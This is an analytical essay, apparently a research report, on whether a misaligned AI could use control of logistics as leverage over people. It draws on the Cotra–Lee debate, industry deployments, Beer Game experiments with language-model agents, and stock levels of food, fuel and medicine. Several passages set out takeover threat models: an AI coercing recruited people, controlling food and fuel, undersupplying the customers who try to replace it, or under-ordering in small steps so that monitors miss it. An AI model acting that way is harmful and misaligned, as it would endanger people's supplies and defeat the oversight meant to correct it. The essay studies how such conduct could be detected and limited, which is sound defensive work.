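Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. The thousands of missing workers knew which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra expects AI to acquire much of this knowledge beforehand, because firms will profit from training it to do those workers' jobs. It could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial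 and error. Her answer is most convincing for chip factories, where demand for AI chips gives firms a strong reason to automate. It is less convincing for the many small suppliers further up the chain, whose work may not repay the cost of training an AI to do it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps, so this part of her forecast also depends on the robots.

Lee, by contrast, expects cheap, specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs, while people carry parts to them, unload driverless lorries and repair whatever breaks. A mine in Chile, for example, would still need someone on site. He would change his mind if production of humanoid robots rose quickly, even if their hands remained clumsy. Cotra would change hers if robotics stagnated or if automation failed to spread through chip and power production.

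AI's leverage may depend more on how many people it needs than on when it stops needing any. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and wants researchers to map the work and track the number. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI might manage with a group it had recruited or coerced. Lee thinks that a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, a society might be possible in which AI makes the decisions and people follow its instructions through earpieces. He doubts that a thousand people would be enough to run it, and hopes that people would refuse to live that way.

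Machines would become self-sufficient before people became dispensable. Cotra's later essay in Planned Obsolescence describes a stage called "adequacy", at which machines can barely keep a sector going by themselves. Losing people then would still be catastrophic for output, so an AI aiming to grow would have reason to keep them until machines contributed more than people did, and perhaps until people only slowed production down.

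### What mutual dependence would prevent

An AI that needs people has a strong reason not to stop all deliveries. Power-station operators, chip engineers and the people who make their tools all have to eat. An AI could try to supply only the people it needed, but it would struggle to work out who they were. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, observed that it is hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy.

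Smaller disruptions carry much less risk for the AI. Delaying medicines to one city's clinics, or giving a friendly firm first claim on scarce lorries, would not threaten its power supply. An AI can also have leverage because removing it would be too disruptive. Mutual dependence does not weaken this form of leverage, because the AI keeps all goods moving, including its own spare parts. Planned Obsolescence likewise warns, in its account of self-sufficiency, that AI systems might take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical work.

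Dependence could even give an AI a motive to seek leverage. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers has to keep them working, and controlling their food and fuel would be one way to do that. An AI's need for people is therefore a better reason to expect people to survive than to expect them to stay in charge.

The two sides can also hold out for different lengths of time. Existing data centres could run for years without new chips, whereas a town without food deliveries would be in trouble much sooner. Cutting off electricity would work faster, because an operator can disconnect a data centre almost at once. But that would also stop whatever the data centre was running, and if that included the region's deliveries, managers would face the same difficult choice as before.

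### The questions that divide the two sides

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact, several of which test the five premises of the case for strong leverage:

1. **How much of what moves does AI decide?**
2. **How long do stocks last?** The answer differs for food, fuel and medicine, and a national average can hide a hospital with two days' supply.
3. **How quickly do firms find other routes and suppliers?** Past blockages show how much spare capacity there was and who went short while firms looked for it.
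4. **What happens when everyone needs an alternative at once?** Switching suppliers can't help much if all the suppliers are short.
5. **Could people run deliveries without the software?** Besides trained staff, they would need records they can trust.
6. **How soon would anyone recognise that an AI was responsible?** In the fuel example, a delay of five days was enough to cause a shortage.
7. **How many people do AI systems need, and for what?** Cotra's tens of millions is a guess.
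8. **Do people who go short obey whoever controls the supplies?**

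## How much of logistics AI systems decide today

An AI system can hold back goods only if its decisions take effect, so it matters what checks a decision must pass before goods move. Delegation to AI can be divided into three levels. At the lowest level, the AI recommends and a person decides. At the middle level, the AI acts within set limits, such as a maximum order value, and passes anything outside them to a person. At the highest level, it acts without routine review, and people look only at summaries or complaints.

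A system can be higher on this ladder than its owner thinks. Suppose a planner has two hours each morning to approve 1,000 suggested orders. That leaves about seven seconds per order, which is enough to notice an order for 6,000 cartons instead of the usual 60, but probably not an order for 40. Although the AI officially only recommends orders, it in effect decides whatever the planner can't catch at a glance.

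### What companies have handed over

The boldest claim comes from C.H. Robinson, an American firm that arranges freight on other companies' lorries, ships and aircraft. In June 2026, it announced that its AI was "autonomously handling 92% of 4PL shipments" (C.H. Robinson, 2026). Fourth-party logistics (4PL) means running a customer's whole transport operation, including choosing the carriers. The company says the figure covers the whole process, from creating the order through routing the shipment and handling any problems in transit to paying the carrier. Hundreds of AI agents do this work in a system called the Lean AI Planner. In slides from May, C.H. Robinson (2026) lists separate agents for quoting, carrier assignment, documents, tracking, booking, appointments and settlement.

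Taken literally, the 92% figure puts the Planner close to the top of the ladder, but it covers only the 4PL business, and the company does not disclose how many of its 37 million yearly shipments that business handles. If it handles a tenth of them, the agents would be handling about 3.4 million a year. "Autonomously" is also imprecise, because it could include or exclude shipments that an employee looked at and did not change. When C.H. Robinson (2025) launched the Planner in August 2025, it described agents and human experts working together.

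A newer system, the Lean AI Engineer, started with less autonomy. It examines a customer's supply chain in about half an hour and recommends changes. One early customer learned that shipping once a week could cut its loads by 17% across 20 locations and save over $1 million a year. Following such advice makes deliveries larger and less frequent, so each missed delivery matters more. The head of the division, Jordan Kass, describes a closed loop in which the Engineer analyzes the Planner's results, adapts the Planner's logic and eventually repairs faults before any person notices them. If that happens, one AI system will be changing the rules another follows, and the customer's staff will have less to approve.

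Agents have taken over quoting more completely than any other task. *Logistics company C.H. Robinson achieved a 45% productivity gain with AI agents* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they now answer a customer's price request in 31 seconds, a task that used to take a specialist 20 minutes. In October 2026, C.H. Robinson introduced agents that cut quoting for international freight, including medical supplies, from days to minutes, according to *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (The STAT Trade Times, 2026). A quote commits the company to a price, but no goods move unless the customer accepts it. Carrier assignment affects shipments more directly, because a load can't move without a carrier.

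C.H. Robinson's chief executive still defends the human part of the work, arguing in *AI is powerful. Human expertise makes it matter* that moving faster doesn't always mean doing better (Bozeman, 2026).

Walmart has to decide which goods to send where, a decision freight brokers mostly leave to their customers. *How Walmart uses AI to limit weather disruptions in its supply chain* (Garland, 2026) reports that the retailer uses AI to work out how to reroute or position stock before severe weather. Walmart also uses digital twins, software models of the supply chain on which planners can test a change before making it, according to *Walmart bets on AI and digital twins to shape its supply* (Gross, 2026). A system like this could have any degree of autonomy, since planners might approve every transfer or only hear about it afterwards. When a storm is forecast, planners have a reason to approve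 transfers quickly, and those transfers determine which towns have to wait for supplies such as bottled water.

Amazon's warehouse robots show how an AI can have complete freedom over a narrow task. In July 2025, Amazon announced that it had put its millionth robot into service. It also announced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements, and said it would cut their travel time by 10%. The software acts without routine review because nobody could approve each turn that thousands of robots make. But it only decides how shelves cross the floor, and other systems decide which customer gets the goods. That October, Amazon announced a pilot of a different system, Project Eluna, which only recommends how to avoid bottlenecks and leaves the decision to the site's managers.

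DHL Supply Chain, the group's warehousing and contract-logistics arm, announced in November 2025 that AI agents from the start-up HappyRobot were scheduling appointments, calling drivers and coordinating urgent warehouse work by phone and email. The agents act within limits, but their scheduling matters because a lorry without a slot at the loading dock waits outside with its cargo. *Logistics enters new AI era as systems begin acting autonomously*, in MHW Magazine, reports that DHL's own trend report describes AI as starting to plan, decide and act across supply chains. That judgement covers the whole industry and comes from a company that sells logistics, so it is weaker evidence than a list of tasks that agents already do.

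Driverless trucks also have a lot of autonomy within a narrow task. Aurora, an American developer, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. Later that month, it put an observer back in the seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, but the software continued to drive. The software steers and brakes without human approval, but it doesn't choose the load or the destination. A misaligned AI would have much more leverage if it, or a system cooperating with it, also dispatched the trucks.

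Ports automated much earlier, mostly without what people would now call AI. A container terminal in Rotterdam has used driverless vehicles since 1993. In 2024, the US Government Accountability Office found some form of automation at all ten of the largest American container ports, though that can mean anything from an automatic gate to an unmanned crane. Labour contracts also limit how much ports hand over to machines. In February 2025, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified an agreement that bars fully automated equipment until 2030.

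In all these cases, software has the most autonomy over decisions that are small, frequent and easy to reverse. Few firms have connected those decisions. The top level of the consultancy BCG's AI maturity scale is a connected, autonomous company whose departments share what their AI systems learn. BCG places no logistics company at that level today. C.H. Robinson's closed loop would come closest if it works as described.

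### What executives report, expect and would accept

Surveys cover far more firms than press releases do, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The largest recent survey, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Mecalux, which sells warehouse equipment and software, covered nearly 2,000 experienced supply-chain and warehouse professionals in 21 countries. According to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational* (2026), 57% of organisations think that by 2028 AI will "make or execute" over a quarter of their day-to-day warehouse decisions by itself.

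The figure is a forecast, and the phrase "make or execute" makes it broad. If a manager chooses a shelf and an AI sends a robot to it, the AI has executed a decision without making one. The AI influences who gets what only when it makes the choice itself. Decisions also vary in importance. A warehouse requires thousands of choices about picking paths for every choice about which hospital to supply first, so AI could pass the 25% mark on picking paths alone.

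The same study has better evidence about current practice. In it, 56% of organisations reported using agentic AI, systems that can act on their own, at large scale or with full integration. About three in four applications had been at their current stage for less than a year. Of the agentic applications respondents described, 51% could move inventory without human approval and 42% could correct data, but only 22% could make commitments to customers and 12% could make financial decisions. The most common arrangement is the middle rung, where the AI works within defined limits while employees watch and can step in.

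Those percentages count applications, so they don't mean that AI decides 51% of stock movements. They do show that firms restrict AI's authority over spending and commitments. That is an odd place to set the limit if the concern is leverage, because an agent that may correct data can change what everyone else believes is in stock, and people may not discover wrong corrections until they go to fetch the goods. Firms appear to treat data correction as routine because each correction costs nothing.

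In August 2025, Indago, a research community of supply-chain and logistics executives at manufacturers, retailers and distributors, asked its members how much autonomy they would be "comfortable giving to an AI agent" in transport. None would grant full autonomy. About 65% preferred a system that acts by itself while people approve exceptions, and 35% wanted a system that proposes actions for people to evaluate before anything happens. Talking Logistics' *Can We Really Trust and Control AI?* reports these results without a sample size, so the survey may have been small.

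The two surveys are compatible, because Indago asked how comfortable executives were with AI in transport, while MIT and Mecalux asked what people expected of AI in warehouses. Most of the executives Indago surveyed would keep people in charge of exceptions, the loads that go wrong, but at least one vendor, C.H. Robinson, says its agents already handle them. Discretion matters most in these cases, since a late ship or a shortage of lorries forces someone to choose which customer waits.

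Smaller surveys give similar results. Only 31% of carriers surveyed by the transport-technology company Trimble supported automation with minimal manual input, according to Trucknews' *Survey*. Calculating arrival times and sending alerts was the task they most often thought suitable for agents, chosen by 59%. In a poll of over 230 executives in Europe and North America, 44% of shippers used AI in transport planning, according to Logistics Business' *Transportation Pulse Report*. Expectations are much higher than current use. In another survey, covered by Chain Store Age, 48% of executives felt very prepared for autonomous transport-management agents by 2030, though 99% had met or expected obstacles.

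In January 2026, BCG and the software firm Alpega surveyed more than 180 experts at shippers and logistics providers on three continents and in the Middle East (BCG, 2026). About 60% of the providers said their main investment priority for the next year or two was to integrate AI into existing systems, which suggests that many have bought AI tools but not yet connected them.

Headline adoption figures are the least useful evidence of how much AI decides. MIT CTL's *State of AI in Warehousing Report*, the predecessor of the November study, found that nine in ten organisations were already using AI or machine learning, but an organisation would qualify even if its managers only read an AI demand forecast. Adoption figures can also understate AI use. Johnson (2025) reports that agents are appearing in virtually every software platform shippers use, and that most logistics professionals suspect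 they already deal with some they can't see. A manager who reports no AI use in a survey may be working with an agent added in a software update.

### How limits fail

Most agents with any authority work within limits, such as a cap on spending. A spending cap stops an agent from ordering too much, but not from ordering too little, which is how it could withhold goods. A firm worried about shortages also needs a minimum, such as a rule that no clinic's stock of insulin may fall below ten days' use without a person's consent.

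Limits on single decisions can also allow large changes in small steps. If an agent may cut a customer's weekly allocation by up to 10% from the previous week without approval, seven 10% cuts in a row would leave the customer with 48% of the original amount, all within the rule. Measuring each cut against a fixed baseline would prevent this, but someone would have to update the baseline when demand changed.

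### Four agents in a supply chain

Firms will keep delegating replenishment to AI only if it does the job well. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested whether it does in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), using the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players form a supply chain, with a retailer at one end, then a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player chooses how much to order from the next one up. Players pay for the stock they hold and for the orders they can't yet fill. They may not talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive.

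In the standard version, customers buy four units a week for four weeks and eight units a week from then on. That one increase throws most teams into disorder. Players see their stock fall, forget the goods already on the way, and order again. The wholesaler mistakes the retailer's panicked orders for real demand and orders too much in turn. The swings in orders grow as they pass from shops back to factories, which specialists call the bullwhip effect.

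Long and colleagues replaced every player with a language model and ran each set-up 30 times, over 25 simulated weeks. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who had played in 12 groups under the same conditions. Without any special preparation, GPT-5 mini cut total costs by 33% relative to the students, and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, cut them by 77%. The best configuration, which added spending limits, shared data and better instructions, cut them by 80%. Earlier models had run up roughly twice the students' costs. Previous studies found that experienced managers get results comparable to students' in this game.

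The averages don't show how much the outcome varied between runs of the identical game. The spread below is the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the mean cost.

| Set-up | Mean cost | Spread | Costliest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
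| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Long and colleagues call the underlying problem "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect compares orders within one game. Agent bullwhip compares the same player's order in the same week across many games with identical customers. If V(k) is the variance of those orders for player k, counting upwards from the retailer, then agent bullwhip occurs when

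V(k) ÷ V(k − 1) > 1

or when one player's variance grows from week to week. If the variance tripled at each of the three steps from retailer to factory, the factory's would be 27 times the retailer's, and its typical deviation about five times as large. In the experiment the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed a great deal.

Even when the researchers held customer demand at exactly four units every week, orders still varied, and the variation still increased over time and further up the supply chain. Asking the model for 10 or even 100 answers to each decision and taking the most common one didn't help either. Random noise would have averaged out, so the remaining variation came from consistently poor judgement, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or ignoring goods in transit.

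One of the two remedies that worked was a budget that capped each agent's total spending, set in the later tests at twice total customer demand. It cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The saving for Qwen-3 4B is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 3% in one place and 22% in another, but the worst runs clearly became much cheaper.

The other remedy was further training. The researchers had the model play many simulated games with varying demand, compared the costs of games played side by side, and trained it to favor the decisions that led to lower costs. One shared model was trained on data from all four players, and a separate copy then played each position, seeing only that position's information. Mean cost fell by 40%. When the researchers instead trained four separate models, each on its own player's costs, the chain did worse than without further training.

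That last result is hard to apply to real supply chains, because the training that worked needs experience and cost data from every stage, and separate firms share little data. A company that owns its warehouses and shops could supply it, but a drug manufacturer, a wholesaler and a pharmacy probably could not, unless they all gave the job to the same provider.

Telling every agent during the game what customers were buying that week also helped, lowering costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it helped a weaker model but distracted the stronger ones.

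Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found a similar bullwhip effect with DeepSeek and GPT models. The variance of orders rose by 74% to 82% along the chain, even though demand followed a stable pattern. They also describe the models as far steadier than people, and the mean variance was indeed much lower, at 39 and 58 for the two basic models against 8,434 and 1,148 in two human studies. But a few human teams with very high variance raised the human means. The typical human team was about as steady as the models, with median variances of 20 and 31 in the human studies against 19 and 23 for the models.

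Both experiments suggest that language models can handle routine replenishment, and firms can now buy far stronger models than GPT-5 mini and Qwen-3 4B. But the Beer Game has one product, accurate records and no competing customers, so a good score is no evidence that an AI would allocate scarce medicine sensibly or cope with a closed port.

### Telling an error from an aim

Unstable orders make it harder to catch an AI that means harm. Suppose a wholesaler's agent places weekly orders that vary around the right quantity with a standard deviation of 20 cartons, then starts deliberately ordering five cartons too few. No single order would reveal this. The average of n orders has a standard deviation of 20 ÷ √n, which falls to 2.5 cartons after 64 orders, so a shortfall of five starts to stand out only after about 15 months.

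Investigators could work faster by rerunning the same ordering decision 64 times in an afternoon. This works only if the firm saved everything the agent saw when it placed the order, kept the exact version of the model, and can rerun the decision without the agent being able to tell it from a real order. Halving the spread in the agent's orders cuts the number needed from 64 to 16, so training that makes an agent more reliable also makes it easier to supervise.

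A consistent shortfall would still not prove intent, because an agent can consistently make a mistake, such as ignoring goods in transit, without any aim behind it. Which customers go short is better evidence. A flaw in reasoning should affect all customers in the same position equally, whereas an agent protecting itself might undersupply the customers trying to replace it. Detecting this pattern would require comparing records across customers, and the firm whose agent is under suspicion may be the only party that has them all.

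Other agents can't be relied on to raise the alarm. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring or deflecting problems. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not. The tasks were not logistical, but the set-up resembles a chain of quoting, booking and tracking agents in which each could assume that another had checked the load.

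### How few firms carry the flow

How much leverage a misaligned AI could gain inside a single firm depends on how concentrated logistics is, whether in the software, the models the software uses, or the firms that own the goods.

Large retailers and manufacturers buy much of their planning and warehouse software from a few vendors, including SAP, Oracle, Blue Yonder, Manhattan Associates and Kinaxis. Even a vendor with a large market share has little control if each customer runs its own copy with its own settings. But if the vendor hosts the software, updates it for everyone and adds AI agents that take actions, a single fault or misaligned goal can affect all its customers.

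An attack on a company that hosts software for other businesses can disrupt several of them at once. On 21 November 2024, ransomware disrupted the computing environment that Blue Yonder, an Arizona company owned by Panasonic, ran for some of its customers. Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, lost the warehouse system for its fresh food and switched to a backup process, and its shops ran short of some products. Sainsbury's, a larger rival that was also a customer, said it had contingency plans in place. In North America, Starbucks lost the system that recorded its baristas' hours, so café managers worked out pay by hand.

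Within a day, the attack disrupted companies in several industries on both sides of the Atlantic, which no single warehouse fire could do. The variety of firms, backups and competitors limited the harm. Morrisons later said the attack had hurt the availability of goods in the run-up to Christmas, but nobody in Britain went hungry, because shoppers could go to another supermarket. Blue Yonder also reported no suspicious activity in its separate public-cloud environment, so the attack did not disrupt all of its customers.

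The ransomware case is an imperfect model for misaligned AI because everyone at Morrisons knew within hours that the system was down. If the same software had kept running and sent slightly too little fresh food to some depots, there would have been no incident to respond to. In 2025 Blue Yonder began selling AI agents for inventory, warehouse and transport work, so its customers' exposure is shifting from outages towards the decisions the software makes.

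Concentration among AI models is harder to see. Planning products from two rival vendors may both use the same model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and so share its flaws, though the two systems would not necessarily act together. Large logistics firms can avoid this dependence. Kahn reports that C.H. Robinson built almost all of its agents itself, on its own models or open-source ones, and spends less than $2 million on running them. A small haulier without C.H. Robinson's 450 engineers will more likely rent agents from a vendor.

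C.H. Robinson's success could also concentrate logistics. Bozeman told Kahn that he wants to offer a "supply chain in a box" so complete that customers would find it irresponsible to keep their own supply-chain department. Customers who accepted would hand over their decisions and lose the staff who could judge them. Bozeman also estimated that a company would need 15 to 20 partners to copy the system. Robinson itself has not been replacing the 11% to 14% of employees who leave each year, although it is hiring for other roles.

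Three wholesalers, McKesson, Cencora and Cardinal Health, distribute more than 90% of prescription drugs in the United States. If each carried 30% and one stopped, the other two would have to handle 50% more to make up the shortfall. AI did not cause this concentration, and the concentration doesn't show that AI decides what these companies ship. But if a wholesaler of that size handed its allocation decisions entirely to one AI system, that system would have influence over nearly a third of the country's prescription drugs, even if no person or other system cooperated with it.

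### What would settle it

Nobody publishes the share of essential goods that moves on an AI's decision alone. Firms could calculate it from logs that many of them already keep. For each order, allocation and carrier assignment, the log would need to record what the software proposed, whether a person reviewed it, how long the review took, and what happened in the end. Then

delegated share = quantity moved on unreviewed decisions ÷ total quantity moved

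Measuring the delegated share by quantity matters because counting orders can mislead. If AI decides 95 of 100 orders but people decide the five largest, which make up 60% of the volume, the delegated share is 40%. Firms would also have to calculate the share separately for each kind of good, since soft drinks sell in such volume that an average across a supermarket's whole range would hide the figure for infant formula.

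The review times would reveal approvals that take seven seconds, but a quick approval is harmless if the reviewer would have caught a bad order. To test this, a manager can slip 50 wrong orders into a month's suggestions and count how many the planners stop. Stopping 45 would show that the review works, while stopping only five would show that the system effectively acts without review, even if the firm's procedures require it. The planted orders should include some that are too small, because a planner who watches for waste may approve those.

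A complete account would also show which vendor hosts each system, which model it runs on, and who can change its instructions. Drug wholesalers would be the sensible place to start, because a regulator could cover most of the American market in a few months by asking three companies.

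## How long stocks of food, fuel and medicine last

If an AI system at one of those wholesalers stopped shipping, the buffer stock further down the chain would determine how long patients could still get medicine. Buffer stock is usually measured in days of cover, which is usable stock divided by daily use. Cover ranges from a few hours for some hospital ward supplies to about nine months for grain in Finland.

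### The arithmetic of running out

A shop with 1,000 tins that sells 100 a day has ten days of cover, or S ÷ d, where S is usable stock and d is daily use. That figure assumes that deliveries stop completely and customers buy as usual. Improvised deliveries would stretch it, as in the fuel example, while extra buying would shorten it. If a fraction f of normal deliveries still arrives and customers buy h times as much as usual, then

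days until stocks run out = S ÷ (d × (h − f))

provided that h is greater than f. Otherwise the stock never runs out. With half the normal deliveries and normal buying (f = 0.5, h = 1), ten days of cover lasts 20 days. If customers also buy twice as much as usual (h = 2), it lasts less than seven.

If the shop had lost all its deliveries but customers had bought as usual, its stock would have lasted the full ten days. A rumour that doubles buying can empty a shop faster than stopping the rest of its deliveries would. The food still exists, but more of it is in the homes of people with money, a car and room to store it, which leaves less for everyone else.

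Replenishment software often sets the size of a buffer from past swings in demand, using the formula

safety stock = z × σ × √L

Here σ is the standard deviation of daily demand, L is the lead time in days, and z depends on how often the firm is willing to run out. With a z of 1.65, the firm runs out in about 5% of order cycles. If σ is 20 units a day and L is nine days, the safety stock is 1.65 × 20 × √9 = 99 units. If customers buy 100 units on an average day, that is about one day's demand.

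This stock is sized for ordinary variation, because the formula assumes the delivery will arrive on the ninth day. If the lorry comes three days late, the shop needs about 300 extra units and has 99. Even a manager who accepted running out only once in a thousand cycles would set z at about 3.09 and hold 185 units, less than two days' use. An AI system that manages replenishment will usually estimate σ as well. If it estimated σ at 10 instead of 20, the buffer would shrink to about 50 units, and in most weeks nobody would notice the change.

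David Simchi-Levi, who also worked on the Beer Game study, developed the comparison of time to survive with time to recover. His method examines how a disruption affects the supply chain, regardless of its cause, as MIT News explains. Every facility's time to survive should exceed its time to recover, according to Supply Chain Dive.

*Managing Risks and Disruptions in Automotive Supply Chain*, by Simchi-Levi and colleagues, explains that a firm can work out what a disruption would do before estimating how likely it is. Ford used this method to find weak points it had overlooked. The method is useful in preparing for misaligned AI because nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a dispatch system will turn against its owner, but a depot manager can work out how long the depot could keep running without it.

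In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague used the two measures to predict that manufacturers in the United States and Europe would start closing plants in mid-March. News reports from the week of 16 March described widespread slowdowns, according to Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026). Governments and firms also began closing workplaces that week to slow infection, which makes the match weaker evidence that the measures work.

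Time to recover is less reliable than time to survive because it depends on what suppliers say about themselves. Firms also use time to survive to find stock they can cut. Simchi-Levi told Supply Chain Dive that 60 weeks is usually far more than a company needs. A firm that follows this approach closely will therefore keep little more stock than it needs for the recovery it expects. If an AI system has corrupted the records, recovery could take much longer than the firm planned.

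### Food

*Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, cites a 2025 government survey on household food stocks. In the survey, 66% of respondents said they had enough non-perishable food to last their household about three days without cooking. The remaining third did not report having that much. The 66% figure does not account for frozen food, or for any rice or pasta that people could cook if they still had power.

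Shops add little to this because they restock continuously and keep little or nothing on site beyond what is on the shelves. The UK government's *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* (2024) warns that serious transport delays could cause short-term shortages because food firms hold so little stock.

Manufacturers and cold stores hold more food, though the National Audit Office gives no figure in days. About half of Britain's food passes through the cold chain, the network of refrigerated warehouses and vehicles. A cold store may hold weeks of frozen vegetables, but it needs electricity to keep them frozen and refrigerated lorries to deliver them.

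When an MP asked in April 2026 how many days of food Britain held, the food minister, Angela Eagle, replied that it had no national stockpiles and no current plans to create any (Eagle (2026), in *Food Supply*). She argued that varied sources at home and abroad make the country's food supply secure.

Recent experience partly supports her. The National Audit Office found that overall food supplies held up through the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and several cyber-attacks, largely because firms quickly switched suppliers or products. But the food supply did not fail outright in any of these events, so nobody knows how well switching would work if it did. If many suppliers failed at once, a reserve would be more useful than switching, provided people could get the food out without the usual software.

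### Fuel

Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of mostly wealthy oil-consuming countries, must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of the previous year's net imports. EU countries must hold 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is greater. IEA members can release oil together in an emergency, as they did in 2026.

Ninety days of net imports is usually less than 90 days of use. A country that uses 100 units of oil a day and produces 40 has net imports of 60. Under the IEA rule it must hold 5,400 units, which would last 54 days if both imports and domestic production stopped. A country that exports more oil than it imports does not have to hold any stocks under the rule, although it also needs fuel.

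Governments can also count oil that companies hold for their ordinary business, including crude that must be refined before it can be used as fuel. American companies normally hold about 25 days' supply of petrol, according to the US Energy Information Administration's weekly figures. Some of that can't be used because it has to stay in pipelines and at the bottom of tanks to keep the system working.

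Filling stations hold much less. A station that sells 10,000 litres a day and orders a tanker when it is down to 20,000 has only two days' supply left at that point. Drivers can quickly buy that up by keeping their tanks fuller, even if they drive no more than usual. Suppose a country has 30 million cars with 50-litre tanks, and worried drivers start keeping their tanks three-quarters full instead of half full. They would buy an extra 375 million litres, which is three days' sales if the country normally sells 125 million litres a day.

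Something like this happened in Britain in September 2021. After reports that a shortage of tanker drivers had closed a few filling stations, motorists rushed to fill up and many more stations ran dry. Oil companies said there was plenty of fuel at refineries and terminals. The 90-day rule could do little to help, because the country had enough oil but too few deliveries to filling stations.

### Medicine

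British pharmacies can keep low stocks because deliveries are frequent. Martin Sawer, head of the wholesalers' trade association, told the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Medicines security* (2025) inquiry that the association's members supply 16,000 pharmacies, hospitals and surgeries about twice a day. Pharmacies can usually get the most common medicines within 24 hours, according to the UK government's *Managing a robust and resilient supply of medicines* (2025).

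Pharmacies have also become less able to cope with a gap in deliveries. James Davies of Community Pharmacy England, which represents pharmacy owners, said that ten years ago, when a regular patient collected a month's medicine, his own pharmacy immediately ordered the next month's pack and kept it on the shelf. Now he waits for the prescription to arrive before ordering, because the business no longer has the cash to hold that stock. That removed up to a month of cover for each regular patient. If deliveries stopped today, a patient whose prescription was due tomorrow might get nothing.

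Hospitals have more protection. Companies that supply medicines to English hospitals under the main national contracts must hold a buffer equal to the previous eight weeks' purchases. If deliveries into the country stopped and hospitals used twice as much as usual, the buffer would last four weeks. It is meant for swings in demand and short breaks in supply. Raising production of a medicine can take months and sometimes years, so the buffer may not be enough if a factory closes. It would be enough for a distribution failure that takes 30 days to repair, provided that hospitals can get the stock.

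Syringes, gloves and similar supplies come from a different organisation, NHS Supply Chain. Its chief executive told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) that it keeps four to six weeks' stock of about 7,000 items, and six to eight weeks' stock of some 350 items with known supply risks. A committee member then repeated the six to eight weeks as if it were the country's reserve of medicines. Britain's drug factories often keep about a year's worth of ingredients, but patients can't use these until a factory has turned them into medicines.

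How long insulin lasts in a shortage can depend heavily on what patients have at home. An unopened pack keeps for months in a refrigerator but only about four weeks at room temperature. Someone with type 1 diabetes who runs out can become dangerously ill within a day or two. Suppose patients receive 28 days' supply at a time and collect the next lot when seven days remain. At any moment they have between seven and 35 days' insulin at home, with an average of 21. If pharmacies ran out, the first patients would have none after a week, and a quarter of all patients would have none after two weeks, even though the average supply was enough for three.

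| Good | Where it is | Stock | Country, year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food that keeps and needs no cooking | Homes | About 3 days, in 66% of households | UK, 2025 | National Audit Office |
| Food in general | Shops | Little or none beyond the shelves | UK, 2026 | National Audit Office |
| Grain | National reserve | About 9 months | Finland, 2026 | National Audit Office |
| Oil | Companies and national reserves | At least 90 days of net imports | IEA members | IEA rule |
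| Medicines for hospitals | Suppliers | 8 weeks, for contracts with the rule | England, 2025 | UK government |
| Medicines for the public | Pharmacies | No national figure; deliveries about twice a day | UK, 2025 | Public Services Committee |
| Other hospital supplies | Central warehouses | 4 to 6 weeks, or 6 to 8 for items at risk | England, 2026 | National Resilience Committee |

### Nine meals and a day without trucks

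The phrase "nine meals from anarchy" goes back to a 1906 remark by the American writer Alfred Henry Lewis. Nine meals is three days' food, which is also how long most British households say they could eat without cooking. That excludes everything they could cook and whatever remains in shops and warehouses. Most healthy adults can also survive for weeks without food if they have water. Three days is therefore a reasonable guess at how long food would last in some households, but far too short for a whole country.

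The American Trucking Associations, which represent trucking companies, have published a more detailed timeline of what would happen if every truck stopped. According to CDLLife's *Without trucks, America stops*, hospitals would run out of syringes and catheters within hours, and within a day food shortages would begin and filling stations would start to run dry. Business Insider reports from the same timeline that car travel would stop after about a week and hospitals would run low on oxygen after seven to ten days.

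The claim about syringes could be true even though NHS Supply Chain holds four to six weeks of stock. England's stock is in central warehouses, so a ward that relies on frequent deliveries could still run out on the first day if no truck could reach it. The timeline is most believable for goods that hospitals and shops receive daily, such as fresh milk.

The scenario is less believable as a forecast, because it assumes that every truck stops and none get moving again. When truckers went on strike in Brazil in 2018, government forces escorted trucks carrying medical supplies to hospitals. A few escorted trucks help a hospital a great deal, since it needs only a tiny share of a country's freight. Trucking companies also have an interest in showing how much everyone depends on them.

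### Why a national total misleads

Some places can have almost none of a medicine even when the national total looks sufficient. If nine towns have 44 days of a medicine and the tenth has four, the average is 40. Davies told the Public Services Committee that the health department focuses on whether the country has enough of a medicine, while patients often go without because demand has risen in one area or their pharmacy no longer keeps spare stock.

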